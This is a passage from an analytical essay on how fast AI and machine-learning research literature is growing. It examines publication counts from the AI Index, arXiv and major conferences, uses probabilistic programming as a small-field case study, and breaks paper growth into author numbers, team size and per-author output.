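The growth rates in the table differ partly because they cover different periods. From 2022 to 2024, the AI Index total grew by about 13% a year, machine-learning papers on arXiv by 18%, and accepted papers at the three conferences by 33%. These rates are closer together than those in the table, but they still differ widely.

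The rest of the difference comes from scope. The three conferences accepted 8,905 papers in 2024, equal to about 3.5% of the AI Index's count for that year. If they doubled in size, the broad total would rise by only a few per cent. Most AI papers appear elsewhere, many in journals that few machine-learning researchers read. That much larger literature has grown more slowly, so a conference count is a reasonable measure of only the most competitive part of the field.

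The choice of arXiv categories matters about as much. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) used every paper in arXiv's cs.AI section up to November 2018. Krenn and colleagues used four categories, including cs.AI, up to 2020, and had 143,000 papers. The two extra years explain some of the difference, but most machine-learning papers were in categories other than cs.AI. That section has since grown much larger. Contaldi counted 6,008 papers listed there in September 2026 alone, more than a third of Hao's 25-year total. His counts include cross-lists, so some of the growth may come from authors adding the cs.AI label more often.

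A single growth rate for a long period can also hide large changes within it. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports that AI preprints on arXiv grew about tenfold every six years between 1993 and 2019, or 47% a year, and that the annual number rose from fewer than 30 to more than 10,000. These figures are inconsistent. Going from 30 to 10,000 papers in 25 years takes growth of 26% a year, and tenfold growth every six years would have led to more than 400,000, so the 47% rate can only describe part of the period.

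Annual growth rates are also noisy when the counts are small. NeurIPS accepted 101 papers in 1989, 143 in 1990 and 144 in 1991, so its growth fell from 42% to less than 1%. Judged by those two changes alone, the field would seem to have grown rapidly and then stagnated.

Total arXiv submissions would also have grown at an increasing rate even if the growth rates of computer science and the other fields had stayed the same. This is because computer science grew faster and so became a larger share of the total. It grew by 24% a year from 2022 to 2025, while everything else grew by 8%. At those rates, the total grows by about 13% a year when computer science makes up 30% of submissions, and by about 16% when it makes up 50%, as it did in September 2026.

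### Did growth slow in 2024?

The AI Index shows the clearest apparent slowdown, with growth falling from 19.7% in 2023 to 6.3% in 2024. A reader who looks only at those two years might conclude that the boom was over.

The series is fairly new. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) switched to OpenAlex and a new classifier, while earlier editions relied on outside providers with different data and methods. Stanford HAI describes the resulting differences as slight, but it is still unsafe to measure growth by comparing totals from old and new editions. The new method also covers only papers that OpenAlex labels as computer science, so it misses, for instance, a sociology paper that uses AI methods but lacks that label.

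The 2025 edition's highlights state that the number of AI papers "nearly tripled" between 2013 and 2023, but its own figures show growth by a factor of 2.4, so even the text of a single edition needs checking.

The 2025 and 2026 editions use the same database and classifier, so their latest years are comparable. The 2023 conference figure is calculated from conferences' share of the total.

| | 2023 (2025 edition) | 2024 (2026 edition) | Change |
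|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 242,740 | 257,890 | +6% |
| Machine learning | 183,780 | 195,890 | +7% |
| Computer vision | 114,610 | 118,490 | +3% |
| Pattern recognition | 62,900 | 59,050 | −6% |
| Natural language processing | 41,400 | 52,990 | +28% |
| Generative AI | 13,070 | 34,210 | +162% |
| Conference papers | about 83,300 | 62,030 | about −25% |
| AI's share of computer science papers | 41.8% | 40.9% | −0.9 points |

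The drop in conference papers can't be real. Accepted papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose by 35% in the same year, and only a collapse at hundreds of other conferences could cancel that out. The likely cause is the delay in matching preprints to conferences that Stanford HAI warns about. The delay leaves some conference papers counted as preprints but doesn't change the total, so it doesn't explain the slowdown by itself. But conference papers that were never preprints could be missing from the total altogether.

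How much could indexing lag hide? For 2024 to have matched the 19.7% growth of 2023, the true total would have to be about 290,600. OpenAlex would then be missing nearly 33,000 papers, or 11% of the total, which is a lot for a count published more than a year after the end of 2024. The total for 2023 gives some reassurance too. The 2026 edition's growth rate implies about 242,600 papers for 2023, almost exactly the figure in the previous edition, so there is no sign that a flood of late records arrived in between. (Stanford HAI may simply have reused the old figure, in which case the comparison is worth nothing.)

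The 2026 edition's headline total may need a smaller correction, because its breakdown by type of publication adds up to about 264,000 papers, 6,000 more than that total. If the larger number is right, growth in 2024 was 8.7%. But the breakdown is also inconsistent with the edition's text. It lists 124,000 journal papers, which is 48% of the headline total, while the text puts the share at 62.8%.

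AI's share of computer science is a better test, because a lag that affects all computer science papers equally cancels out. The share nearly doubled from 21.6% in 2013 to 41.8% in 2023, then fell to 40.9% in 2024. The totals and shares imply that computer science as a whole grew by about 8.5% in 2024, faster than AI. This is the best evidence in the AI Index for a real slowdown, but it covers only one year, and the gaps in conference records may have affected AI more than other subjects.

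The growth rate for 2023 implies about 202,800 papers in 2022, so the total grew by an average of 7.9% a year from 2013 to 2022. Growth of 6.3% is slightly below that average, and 8.7% would be slightly above it. Most likely, the broad literature had one very fast year in 2023 and then returned to roughly its usual pace, with some papers still missing from the latest count.

### A slowdown that people saw in 2015

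In 2015, a commenter on an online forum had already suggested that the exponential growth of machine-learning research might be weakening, after searching Scopus for "machine learning" and "pattern recognition" and plotting the number of papers by year. The commenter guessed that newcomers had to learn so much before they could contribute that the field had reached diminishing returns.

The commenter, writing in 2015, told readers to ignore the tiny count for 2016, which consisted of papers due out that year. But the 2015 count was also too low because the year was not over.

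Another participant asked how much of the effect came from changes in names, and what the charts for "deep learning" or "neural nets" looked like. The commenter didn't know, but the vocabulary was changing at the time. Krenn and colleagues built a network of the concepts in arXiv's AI papers, linking two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. "Machine learning" became the most-linked concept in 2013, and "neural network" overtook it in 2015. Hao found the same shift in the abstracts of cs.AI papers, where neural networks overtook rival methods during the 2010s. A search for the two older phrases was therefore likely to miss some of the fastest-growing work.

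The field then went through one of the fastest expansions in its history. The number of deep-learning papers on arXiv grew almost sixfold in five years, and in 2025 the three conferences accepted more than four times as many papers as in 2019. The broad literature grew much more slowly, by an average of 7.9% a year from 2013 to 2022 according to the AI Index, which is compatible with some loss of pace after 2015. But the commenter was wrong to infer from a few years of keyword counts that the field was close to its limits.

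### Exponential or S-shaped?

The 2015 comment raises a general problem. Growth can't stay exponential for ever, so at some point the curve must bend, and it would be useful to see the bend coming. The usual model is the logistic curve, the S-shape that Price expected for science:

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here N is the number of papers per year, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and m is the year in which output reaches half the ceiling. At any moment the growth rate is

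g = r × (1 − N/K)

While N is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. When output is at 10% of the ceiling, the proportional growth rate is still 90% of its initial value. It falls to half only when output reaches half the ceiling, leaving little time for warning.

The number of papers accepted at the three conferences grew by 36% in 2020, 27% in 2021 and only 7% in 2022. An analyst at the end of 2022 would have had four data points and good reason to suspect a ceiling. As a test, the table shows what the two curves would have predicted if fitted by least squares to only the years 2019 to 2022.

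| Year | Accepted papers | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 2,850 | 2,690 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 3,510 | 3,740 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 4,330 | 4,560 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 5,340 | 5,070 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 6,570 | 5,340 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 8,100 | 5,480 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 9,980 | 5,540 |

The logistic curve fits the first four years better, with a typical error of about 2%, against 6% for the exponential. Its ceiling is about 5,600 papers a year, which the conferences passed the next year and had more than doubled by 2025. The exponential forecast was closer but also too low by 2025, because growth rose to 32%, 35% and then 38% a year.

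The logistic curve's close fit to four data points is little evidence that growth follows that curve, because it has three adjustable parameters (K, r and m), one more than the exponential. A single weak year was enough to produce the fitted ceiling.

Even with all seven years of data, from 2019 to 2025, the conference paper counts are too scattered to show whether growth is exponential or logistic. The fitted exponential grows by 27% a year and has a typical error of 6%. A logistic curve with an assumed ceiling of 100,000 papers a year fits about as well, with a typical error of 7%. The two curves never differ by more than about 1% over those years, while the actual count for 2022 is 10% below one and 11% below the other. Their later projections differ much more. The exponential gives about 37,000 papers for 2030 and 123,000 for 2035, while the logistic gives 31,000 and 62,000.

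With a ceiling of 100,000, growth should have slowed from about 28% a year in 2019 to 25% in 2025. The actual rate varied between 7% and 38%, too much for a drop of three percentage points to be visible.

Growth may also consist of several exponential periods with different rates, which neither curve allows for. Bornmann and colleagues found this pattern for science as a whole, and *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) reports it for the use of AI in other sciences. On a logarithmic axis, the share of papers using AI follows a straight line within each of three eras (machine learning, deep learning and generative AI), and each line is steeper than the one before. If the machine-learning literature grows in the same way, a slowdown at the end of one era would be weak evidence about growth in the next.

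### The latest counts

Conference acceptances show no slowdown in 2026. ICLR and ICML have accepted 11,979 papers, only 270 fewer than those two and NeurIPS accepted in all of 2025, and NeurIPS does not meet until December. If NeurIPS repeats its 2025 total, the three will reach about 17,300, a rise of 41%. The October newsletter from NeurIPS (2026) gives no total for the main track, but it announces a separate track for 88 journal papers, which a count of the year's new research should leave out.

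The number of accepted papers depends on organisers' decisions as well as on the amount of research. At NeurIPS and CVPR, acceptances have stayed close to a quarter of submissions, so for now they roughly track the number of papers submitted. If organisers capped the programme because they ran out of reviewers or space, acceptances would level off even if researchers wrote as many papers as before. A cap would not limit submissions in the same way, but submission totals count some papers more than once, because researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference.

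The arXiv results are more mixed. Contaldi looked for changes in each category's growth rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the monthly counts, after adjusting for the season and the number of weekdays. He then tested whether allowing one change of slope improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. The table compares January to September of each year with the same months of the year before.

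| arXiv group | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cs.LG (machine learning) | 20% | 25% |
| cs.AI | 41% | 43% |
| cs.CL (language) | 21% | 19% |
| All computer science | 24% | 33% |
| Everything else | 10% | 28% |

Only the language category has clearly slowed. It grew by an average of 44% a year from 2022 to 2025, but the best-fitting date for the start of the slowdown is early 2024, and since December 2025 it has been 21% below its earlier trend. It is still growing by about a fifth each year. cs.AI shows no clear change in its growth rate, and there is only weak evidence that growth in cs.LG has recently sped up.

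The number of machine-learning papers on arXiv seems to be growing more slowly than in the 2010s. Krenn and colleagues' doubling time corresponds to growth of 44% a year, more than twice the recent rate for cs.LG. The comparison isn't exact, because their four categories include cs.AI, which is still growing at the old pace. The lower rate also applies to a much larger base. cs.LG received 5,730 papers, including cross-lists, in September 2026. At that pace, it would take a little over nine months to match the 52,909 papers that Dunham and colleagues found in cs.LG and stat.ML from 2010 to 2019.

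Total arXiv submissions have become a poor measure of AI research. They reached a record 40,363 in September 2026, but the sharpest change was outside computer science, where the growth rate rose from 10% to 28%. Mathematics papers without a computer science listing more than doubled in a year, from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203.

Later figures will also be harder to compare with earlier ones because, since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each submitter only two new papers a month. The rule had no visible effect on the total in its first three weeks. By 23 October, arXiv had received 31,672 submissions, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025. If the count flattens in the coming months, analysts will have to work out whether researchers are writing fewer papers or holding papers back because of the limit.

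## What does probabilistic programming show about counting a small field?

Probabilistic programming means writing statistical models as computer programs and leaving the calculations to general-purpose software. It lies between machine learning, statistics and the study of programming languages, and it makes up a small part of the AI literature. People in the field agree that it has grown. In her Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Program Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, Gorinova (2022) writes that it grew significantly over the previous decade.

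That growth is hard to quantify because there appears to be no published year-by-year count of papers on probabilistic programming, whether from Scopus, OpenAlex, dblp (a free bibliography of computer science), theses or surveys. The available substitutes are phrase searches, software citations, conference programmes and download figures, which measure different things.

### How a probabilistic program works

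Suppose someone finds an old coin and wants to know how often it lands heads. She flips it ten times and gets eight heads. The true rate could be 80%, but it could also be 60% with some luck. A probabilistic program for this problem needs only two lines:

x ~ uniform(0, 1)

observe 8 heads from binomial(10, x)

The first line draws x, the coin's unknown rate of heads, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the flips. The second line conditions on the data, eight heads in ten flips. An inference engine, the part of the software that does the calculations, then returns a distribution showing how probable each value of x is given those flips.

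The simplest engine would run the program thousands of times. Each time it would draw a new x, simulate ten flips and keep x only if exactly eight came up heads. About one run in 11 passes this test. The surviving values average 0.75, and 95% of them lie between 0.48 and 0.94. The average is below 0.8 because the program draws low rates as often as high ones, and ten flips are too few to outweigh that completely.

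According to van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, a coin of unknown bias is nearly the simplest possible model. Real models can have thousands of unknowns, and the simple engine soon becomes too slow for them. Even for this coin, only one run in 1,001 would match the data from 1,000 flips. Practical engines use much faster methods, but the user's program stays the same. Without such software, van de Meent and colleagues explain, a statistician who changed the model often had to write a new inference algorithm.

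### From BUGS to a conference

The history of the software gives a rough idea of what a count should pick up. *Past, Present, and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference*, by Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues, traces it to BUGS, a project that began in 1989 at the Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge. BUGS users describe how the quantities in a model depend on each other, and the software samples one unknown at a time, a method called Gibbs sampling. This kind of software dominated from the early 1990s to the early 2010s.

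Church, a research language from a different tradition, was an early "universal" language, in which a program can make random choices anywhere, so even the number of unknowns can vary between runs. Stan, which appeared in 2012, is less flexible but much more widely used. It uses the slope of the probability function to update many unknowns at once, which works far better than Gibbs sampling when the unknowns are strongly correlated.

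DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded the field in the 2010s through a programme called Probabilistic Programming for Advanced Machine Learning, which supported three of the four people who wrote *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*. By December 2014, the field had reached its third workshop at NeurIPS, but American Scientist reported in 2015 that most of the languages were still experimental. Companies then took an interest. In an interview for *Probabilistic Programming*, a 2018 talk at QCon New York, the speaker's main examples were Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet and Uber's language Pyro, which runs on the deep-learning library PyTorch. The field has had its own conference, PROBPROG, since 2018.

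It isn't obvious which parts of this history to count. The field is more than 35 years old if the count includes BUGS, but much younger if it includes only universal languages, which would also exclude Stan, the field's most popular tool. Štrumbelj and colleagues note that universal languages have no agreed definition, and they consider them more a subject of research than tools for general practical use.

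### Searching for the phrase

Searching titles and abstracts for "probabilistic programming" misses many papers that use it, though the search is easy to repeat for every year. Most people who use Stan, a probabilistic programming language, never write code in it. They use packages such as Prophet, or brms, which fits common statistical models from a one-line formula. More than 140 packages for R, a programming language for statistics, rely on Stan. A psychologist who fits a model with brms has little reason to mention probabilistic programming in the abstract.

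Leaving out the psychologist is a mistake only if the count is meant to measure use of the method rather than research on it. But searching for the phrase also misses some of the research. A paper that made Stan's main algorithm twice as fast, for example, might mention only the name of the algorithm's family, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

The phrase "probabilistic programming" can also cover a different kind of work. A mathematics database's entry for the book *Foundations of probabilistic programming* includes a related work that analyses how much computation is needed by data structures that make random choices. Such programs use randomness, but not to learn an unknown quantity from data.

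The total also depends on the label. Scinapse's *information about Bayesian programming field* lists 756 papers under "Bayesian programming", which some people would treat as a synonym for probabilistic programming. That total covers all years, so it can't show growth. By 2021, about six times as many papers had cited Stan, PyMC or one of their companion packages.

### Citations of software

That larger number comes from Baldwin (2021), who was writing grant applications for Stan and wanted to compare its use with that of deep-learning software. Many of the packages had no journal paper to cite when they came out, so he searched the text of reference lists for the packages' names instead of relying on the links between papers in Scopus.

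Searches for the software's names also matched unrelated text. A search for "rstan", Stan's interface for R, found an old MIT web address containing the same letters, so Baldwin excluded references that mentioned MIT. "Stan" is also a first name, so he counted a match only if it included the surnames of two of Stan's developers or the address of its website. "PyMC", the name of a popular Python package, also appeared in chemistry papers. After these corrections, he estimated from an informal check that about 5% of the matches were wrong, but he did not estimate how many papers he had missed.

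Automatic methods can make worse mistakes. Ecosyste.ms' *Projects*, part of a service that links papers to the software they mention, lists 150 papers for a genomics package called STAN. One is a study of how people process angry and neutral faces, which almost certainly used Stan, the probabilistic programming language.

Baldwin found about 4,600 papers that cited the Bayesian packages and nearly 35,000 that cited TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras, the main deep-learning packages. (Bayesian statistics is the approach in the coin example, where data update an initial distribution.) The balance varies enormously between subjects:

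| Subject of the journal | Papers citing Bayesian packages | Papers citing deep-learning packages | Bayesian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 798 | 119 | 87% |
| Agricultural and biological sciences | 1,275 | 820 | 61% |
| Environmental science | 790 | 949 | 45% |
| Physics and astronomy | 494 | 4,812 | 9% |
| Computer science | 727 | 29,365 | 2% |

Only about one in six of the Bayesian papers was in computer science. Most of the others presumably used the software to study something else, such as memory or fish stocks. Citations of tools are therefore a fair measure of how widely scientists use probabilistic programming, but a poor measure of how much research is done on it. A successful tool can gain thousands of citations while only a handful of people work to improve it. The paper that introduced PyMC3, a version of PyMC, had over 650 citations when PeerJ interviewed one of the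 people who wrote it, including 268 from 2019 in fields from chemistry to neuroscience.

The totals also depend on which tools are on the list. Baldwin left out BUGS and its close relative JAGS because he included only software in current development, and he says that adding them would have doubled his Bayesian count. He also left out emcee, a sampling package popular with astronomers, but added it after a reader questioned the omission. Baldwin reports in his forum thread *Deep learning and Bayesian modeling citation comparision, surprising to me, comments sought* that this raised the Bayesian count for physics and astronomy from 494 to 4,329, and its share from 9% to 47%. Emcee supplies an inference method but no modelling language, so there is a case for including it and a case for leaving it out.

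The count also depends on the database. The paper on emcee had 6,039 citations in Google Scholar, whereas Baldwin found 4,229 papers when he searched Scopus for the name. He suggests that Google Scholar gives higher numbers because it includes sources without peer review, such as arXiv.

The nearest thing to a yearly series is a chart in the forum post *Stan ecosystem metrics*, which plots papers that mention Stan or its companion packages by year and subject. The chart calls for caution because the post's first total, 5,391 papers, was too high. After another user asked whether these were unique, the person who had compiled them checked the numbers against Scopus's website and corrected the total to 3,678, a fall of 32%. Adding up the subject totals would have been even more misleading, because Scopus can assign a journal to several subjects. In Baldwin's later data, the 27 subject totals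 add up to 10,599, more than twice the number of papers.

### Conferences and journals

Counting the papers at a field's own venues avoids most of these problems, since people who submit to a conference on probabilistic programming generally work on it. But PROBPROG began 29 years after BUGS, so its programmes cover only the most recent part of the field's history. As with arXiv, the count could also rise simply because researchers moved their papers to the conference from other venues.

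Much of the work on probabilistic programming appears outside machine-learning venues. Gorinova's thesis, for example, is based on three papers. The first was published in a programming-languages journal in 2019, the second at ICML in 2020, and the third in another programming-languages journal in 2022. A count of papers at the main machine-learning conferences would include only the second. A database that includes theses might list four works, although the thesis largely reprints the three papers.

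Newer work comes from still other communities, including software testing. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow*, Jarma, Dall and colleagues (2026) turned 17 checks recommended in a popular statistics textbook into automatic tests and ran them on 59 PyMC models. This is plainly research on probabilistic programs, but someone counting from a fixed list of machine-learning and statistics venues could easily miss it.

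### Downloads

Download figures are attractive because they are free, current and large. Štrumbelj and colleagues collected them for Python packages in 2022, with matplotlib, a general plotting package, for comparison:

| Package | What it is | Downloads in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| matplotlib | General plotting | 339.8 million |
| pystan | Interface to Stan | 30.4 million |
| cmdstanpy | Another interface to Stan | 30.1 million |
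| prophet | Forecasting with Stan | 12.3 million |
| tensorflow-probability | Google's probability library | 10.7 million |
| pymc3 | PyMC under its old name | 4.3 million |
| pyro-ppl | Pyro | 3.4 million |
| pymc | PyMC under its new name | 0.7 million |

Pystan's sevenfold lead over PyMC3 in downloads does not show that it has seven times as many users. Installing one package often downloads others that it needs, so someone who installs a sales-forecasting tool may unknowingly add to the count for a Stan interface. Many downloads also come from automated systems that reinstall a project's packages and rerun its tests whenever someone changes the code. A team that makes 20 changes a day on 250 working days would download each package 5,000 times a year if its system kept no local copies. Štrumbelj and colleagues warn about both effects but still consider the figures a reasonable guide to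 relative popularity in most cases.

Citation counts suggest that this is too generous, at least for pystan. In 2022 it had 31 times as many downloads as rstan, the equivalent interface for R, although the R figure covers only one major download site. But in Baldwin's subject totals, rstan has 16 times as many citations as pystan (1,991 to 122). Automated systems and business users, who rarely publish papers, probably account for much of the difference between downloads and citations. Ecosyste.ms lists nearly 1.6 million downloads of pystan in one month, but only five papers that mention it.

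Growth in downloads is even less reliable than the totals. As automated testing spreads, downloads rise for almost all software. In *Point of all this*, Baldwin therefore compares a package's trend with that of a general package such as ggplot2, R's equivalent of matplotlib. This removes growth that affects all packages, but not a jump caused by a popular package starting to depend on the one being measured. Name changes can also mislead. PyMC3 became PyMC with version 4, and both names were in use in 2022. An analyst who tracked only one name could mistake the move from "pymc3" to "pymc" for a decline or a surge in the project's use.

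### When a few papers change the growth rate

Even a perfect list of papers would not give a precise growth rate for a small field. Suppose a field publishes 40 papers one year and 44 the next, a rise of 10%, and 12 of the 44 are in a special issue of a journal. If the issue had come out in December instead of January, the counts would have been 52 and 32, a fall of 38%, for the same research. The same shift would barely change the growth rate of a field with 40,000 papers a year.

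*Application of AI to formal methods* (2024) counts papers in another small field, the use of AI in proving mathematically that software and hardware behave correctly. It found 32 papers from 2019, 48 from 2020, 39 from 2021, 51 from 2022 and 21 from 2023. The 2023 count is incomplete because the search took place before the year ended, and including it would make the field appear to shrink by 10% a year.

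The other four counts go up, down and up again. If papers appear independently of each other, the chance variation in a yearly count is roughly its square root, or about 7 for a count of 48. For the difference between two counts, it is roughly the square root of their sum. This is 9.3 for 48 and 39, so chance alone would often produce a drop as large as the nine papers in 2021.

The same reasoning applies to the growth rate. For a change from N1 papers to N2 papers over t years, the typical error of the continuous rate is

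√(1/N1 + 1/N2) / t

The number of probabilistic programming papers rose from 32 in 2019 to 51 in 2022, a logarithmic growth rate of 0.155 a year, or 17% annual growth. The standard error of the logarithmic rate is 0.075, so within two standard errors, true growth could be between about zero and 36% a year. With 100 times as many papers in both years, the range would be only 15% to 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger in both cases, because groups of papers often come from the same workshop, grant or research group.

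The growth rate also depends on how it is calculated. Comparing the first and last complete years gives 17% a year, fitting a line through the logarithms of all four counts gives 13%, and comparing the combined total for 2019 and 2020 with that for 2021 and 2022 gives only 6%. All three methods are defensible, but they imply doubling times ranging from four and a half to nearly 12 years. For a field this small, it is more honest to report totals for several years at a time than a yearly growth rate.

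One advantage of a small field is that a person can read every candidate abstract. At two minutes each, 1,000 abstracts take about 33 hours. An analyst could search broadly for probabilistic programming, including the names of the main tools and algorithms, and then reject the irrelevant papers individually. This would solve the problem of precision, but the count would still omit any papers the search missed.

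### Growing while losing share

A field can also publish more papers every year and still become a smaller part of machine learning. In this invented example, the field grows by 10% a year and machine learning by 25%:

| Year | The field's papers | All machine-learning papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20,000 | 0.50% |
| 5 | 161 | 61,000 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 259 | 186,000 | 0.14% |

The output of probabilistic programming rises 2.6-fold in ten years, while its share halves every 5.4 years. Both figures are correct, so an advocate could cite the rising output and a critic could cite the falling share.

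The result also depends on the comparison group. Stanford HAI's broad count grew by 8.8% a year, while the number of papers at the three main conferences grew by 29% a year. If a field grew by 10% a year in both, its share would rise by about 1% a year in the broad count and fall by 15% a year at the conferences.

Probabilistic programming may well have lost share in this way. When Baldwin plotted citations on a logarithmic scale, those to deep-learning software appeared to be growing faster than those to Bayesian software. He had heard that grant reviewers were turning down work on Stan because they assumed that deep learning had taken over. In *Article on relative research impact of Bayesian modeling (Stan/PyMC3) vs deep learning*, he wrote that he had been using a page or two of his proposals to argue against this view. A falling share would not have shown that the reviewers were right,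 because the number of people using Stan could still have grown every year.

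## Why are so many more papers being written?

The number of papers in a year depends on how many people write them, how many papers each person puts their name to, and how many names are on each paper:

papers = active authors × papers per author ÷ authors per paper

An active author is anyone with at least one paper that year. The formula divides by authors per paper because a paper with five authors appears on five people's publication lists. If 100 researchers each list three papers, and every paper has five authors, the lists contain 300 entries but only 60 distinct papers.

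Fractional output is an author's average output when co-authors share credit equally. It equals papers per author divided by authors per paper, which is 0.6 papers a year in the example. If fractional output stays constant, the number of papers can rise only as fast as the number of authors.

### More authors in bigger teams

Li, Niu and colleagues measured every term of this identity for arXiv in *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026). The table compares averages for 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The AI column covers eight arXiv categories, including cs.LG, cs.CV and cs.CL. The first two rows are calculated from their reported growth rates.

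| | All computer science | AI categories |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | ×12.2 | ×42 |
| Active authors | ×14.3 | ×46 |
| Papers per author | ×1.53 | ×1.70 |
| Authors per paper | ×1.80 | ×1.87 |

Growth in the number of authors accounts for all of the growth in computer science papers, and was slightly faster. The average author was named on 2.36 papers a year, up from 1.54, but the average team also grew, from 2.64 people to 4.75. When credit for each paper is divided equally among its authors, output per author fell from 0.58 papers a year to 0.50.

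Other sources also show that teams have grown. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025), by Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, finds that the average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. At NeurIPS, the average roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

Bigger teams can also inflate the number of authors. If a group starts listing the engineer who maintains its computers as an author, it gains an active author without doing more research. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with only the first author of each paper. From 2010–2012 to 2021–2023, growth in the number of first authors still accounted for 99% of the growth in papers.

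*Position* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the AI conference system is unsustainable, gives a much higher figure for individual output. Its abstract states that publication rates per author have more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. This figure is the number of papers divided by the number of university faculty, using data from the ranking site CSRankings. Most of a professor's papers are written with students, who aren't counted. A professor with five students who each lead one paper a year would have an output of five on this measure, although the six of them produce less than one paper per person. The doubling is evidence that research groups publish more per professor, but it doesn't show that individual researchers write twice as fast.

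### Who the new authors are

Turnover among authors was also large, even though the average was stable. Li and colleagues divided arXiv's computer science authors into four groups by whether they published there in 2021 and 2025. The last column is the number of authors multiplied by their fractional output.

| Authors | Number | Output each, 2021 | Output each, 2025 | Effect on total papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
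| First arXiv paper after 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.328 | +66,900 |
| Earlier authors, absent in 2021 | 36,574 | – | 0.493 | +18,000 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 | +19,700 |
| Active in 2021 only | 87,539 | 0.342 | – | −29,900 |

Authors who were active in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output by 41%, which accounts for about a quarter of the net increase of 74,700 papers. The average across all authors barely changed because two-thirds of the authors in 2025 were newcomers, who publish much less. Some of the 41% increase must be normal career progress, since a doctoral student in 2021 might have had students of their own by 2025.

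The gains were also very uneven. In 2025, about 2,500 people, less than 1% of authors, each produced more than four papers when credit for each paper is divided among its authors. Together they produced 11% of the total. Among authors who were in the top 5% for first-author papers in 2018–2020 and were active in both years, average output rose by about a third, but the median stayed at two papers a year.

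Much of arXiv's growth reflects researchers who already published elsewhere and began to post preprints. Li and colleagues matched authors to outside records and found that about three-quarters of those who first posted a computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. This helps explain why arXiv grew much faster than dblp, a computer science bibliography. From 2010 to 2023, the annual number of computer science papers on arXiv rose 12.3-fold, while the number of journal and conference papers in dblp only doubled. That is growth of about 5.5% a year, close to the rate for science as a whole. Over the same period, the share of dblp's active authors who also had an arXiv preprint rose by 25 percentage points.

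The new authors' countries are harder to identify, because arXiv doesn't record where authors work. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, inferred locations from the text of 2.5 million papers from arXiv and a biomedical archive. They started with email addresses, because country names can be ambiguous (Georgia is also an American state), and could locate 92% of the papers. In computer science, the growth in the number of papers sped up after 2022, and teams in Asia began to expand faster. So Asia probably supplied a good part of the recent increase in author numbers, although larger teams don't necessarily write more papers.

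### Machine learning in other sciences

Some of the new authors come from other disciplines. In 2024, about 26,000 people posted their first computer science paper on arXiv after publishing only in other subjects. Of these, 40% came from life sciences and medicine and 35% from engineering. Li and colleagues found that the size of this group had grown 20-fold since 2010, while the number of newcomers who had already published in computer science had grown sevenfold.

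Most papers that apply machine learning never appear in arXiv's computer science section. Of the 4.9 million publications that Méndez Isla and colleagues collected from OpenAlex, 28% are in computer science, 23% in engineering and 15% in medicine. Environmental science and social science follow with 4% each, and 21 other fields make up the rest. The figure for medicine is probably too high, because the search terms included logistic regression.

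Machine-learning papers make up 15% of computer science papers but only 3% of those in medicine, which has a huge literature. If that 3% doubled to 6%, the whole collection would grow by 15%. The machine-learning literature could therefore keep expanding for a long time through applications alone. Méndez Isla and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shi and colleagues, which found that the number of AI-related papers in PubMed, the main medical database, rose 36-fold between 2000 and 2022, or about 18% a year.

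The machine-learning literature can grow without anyone writing more papers, when researchers in other fields adopt its methods. A radiologist who used to measure tumours by hand and now uses a neural network may publish as often as before, but her new papers will count as machine learning.

### Incentives and resubmission

Hiring and promotion committees look at publication lists, where a joint paper normally appears as one full entry. Suppose five colleagues each write one paper a year alone. If they start helping with each other's work and all sign every paper, each can list five papers a year, though the group still produces only five. This would raise both papers per author and authors per paper, as has happened on arXiv. Real collaboration has the same effect, so the pattern doesn't prove that people are padding their lists. The pattern isn't new either. Li and colleagues cite a 2016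 study by Fanelli and Larivière, who found that early-career researchers' publication lists had grown longer, while their output stayed nearly stable when credit for each paper was divided among its coauthors.

Chen and colleagues blame a "publish or perish" culture for much of the pressure on conferences. Part of their evidence is an analysis of 405 discussion threads on Reddit's machine-learning forum, 71% of which a program rated as negative. This is weak evidence, because people with a grievance are more likely to start a thread. Pressure to publish has also existed for decades, so it can explain why output is high, but not why it is rising unless the pressure is increasing, and nobody seems to have measured whether it is.

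Resubmission has a clearer effect, but on submissions rather than papers. Suppose researchers finish N new papers a year, conferences accept a share a of submissions, and authors send a share r of the rejected papers to another conference. Once the system settles down, the year's submissions S consist of the new papers plus the resubmitted ones:

S = N + r(1 − a)S, so S = N / (1 − r(1 − a))

Suppose researchers write 10,000 new papers a year, the acceptance rate is 25%, and authors resubmit 60% of rejected papers. There are then about 18,200 submissions a year. If authors resubmit 80% instead, the total rises to 25,000, which is 37% more submissions from the same 10,000 papers.

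Chen and colleagues argue that rising rejections at NeurIPS must be increasing the number of resubmissions, but they don't measure how many there are. Without that number, we can't tell how much of the growth in submissions comes from new papers and how much from resubmitted ones. Counting arXiv preprints mostly avoids this problem, because authors who revise a rejected paper normally update the existing preprint.

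### How much writing involves AI?

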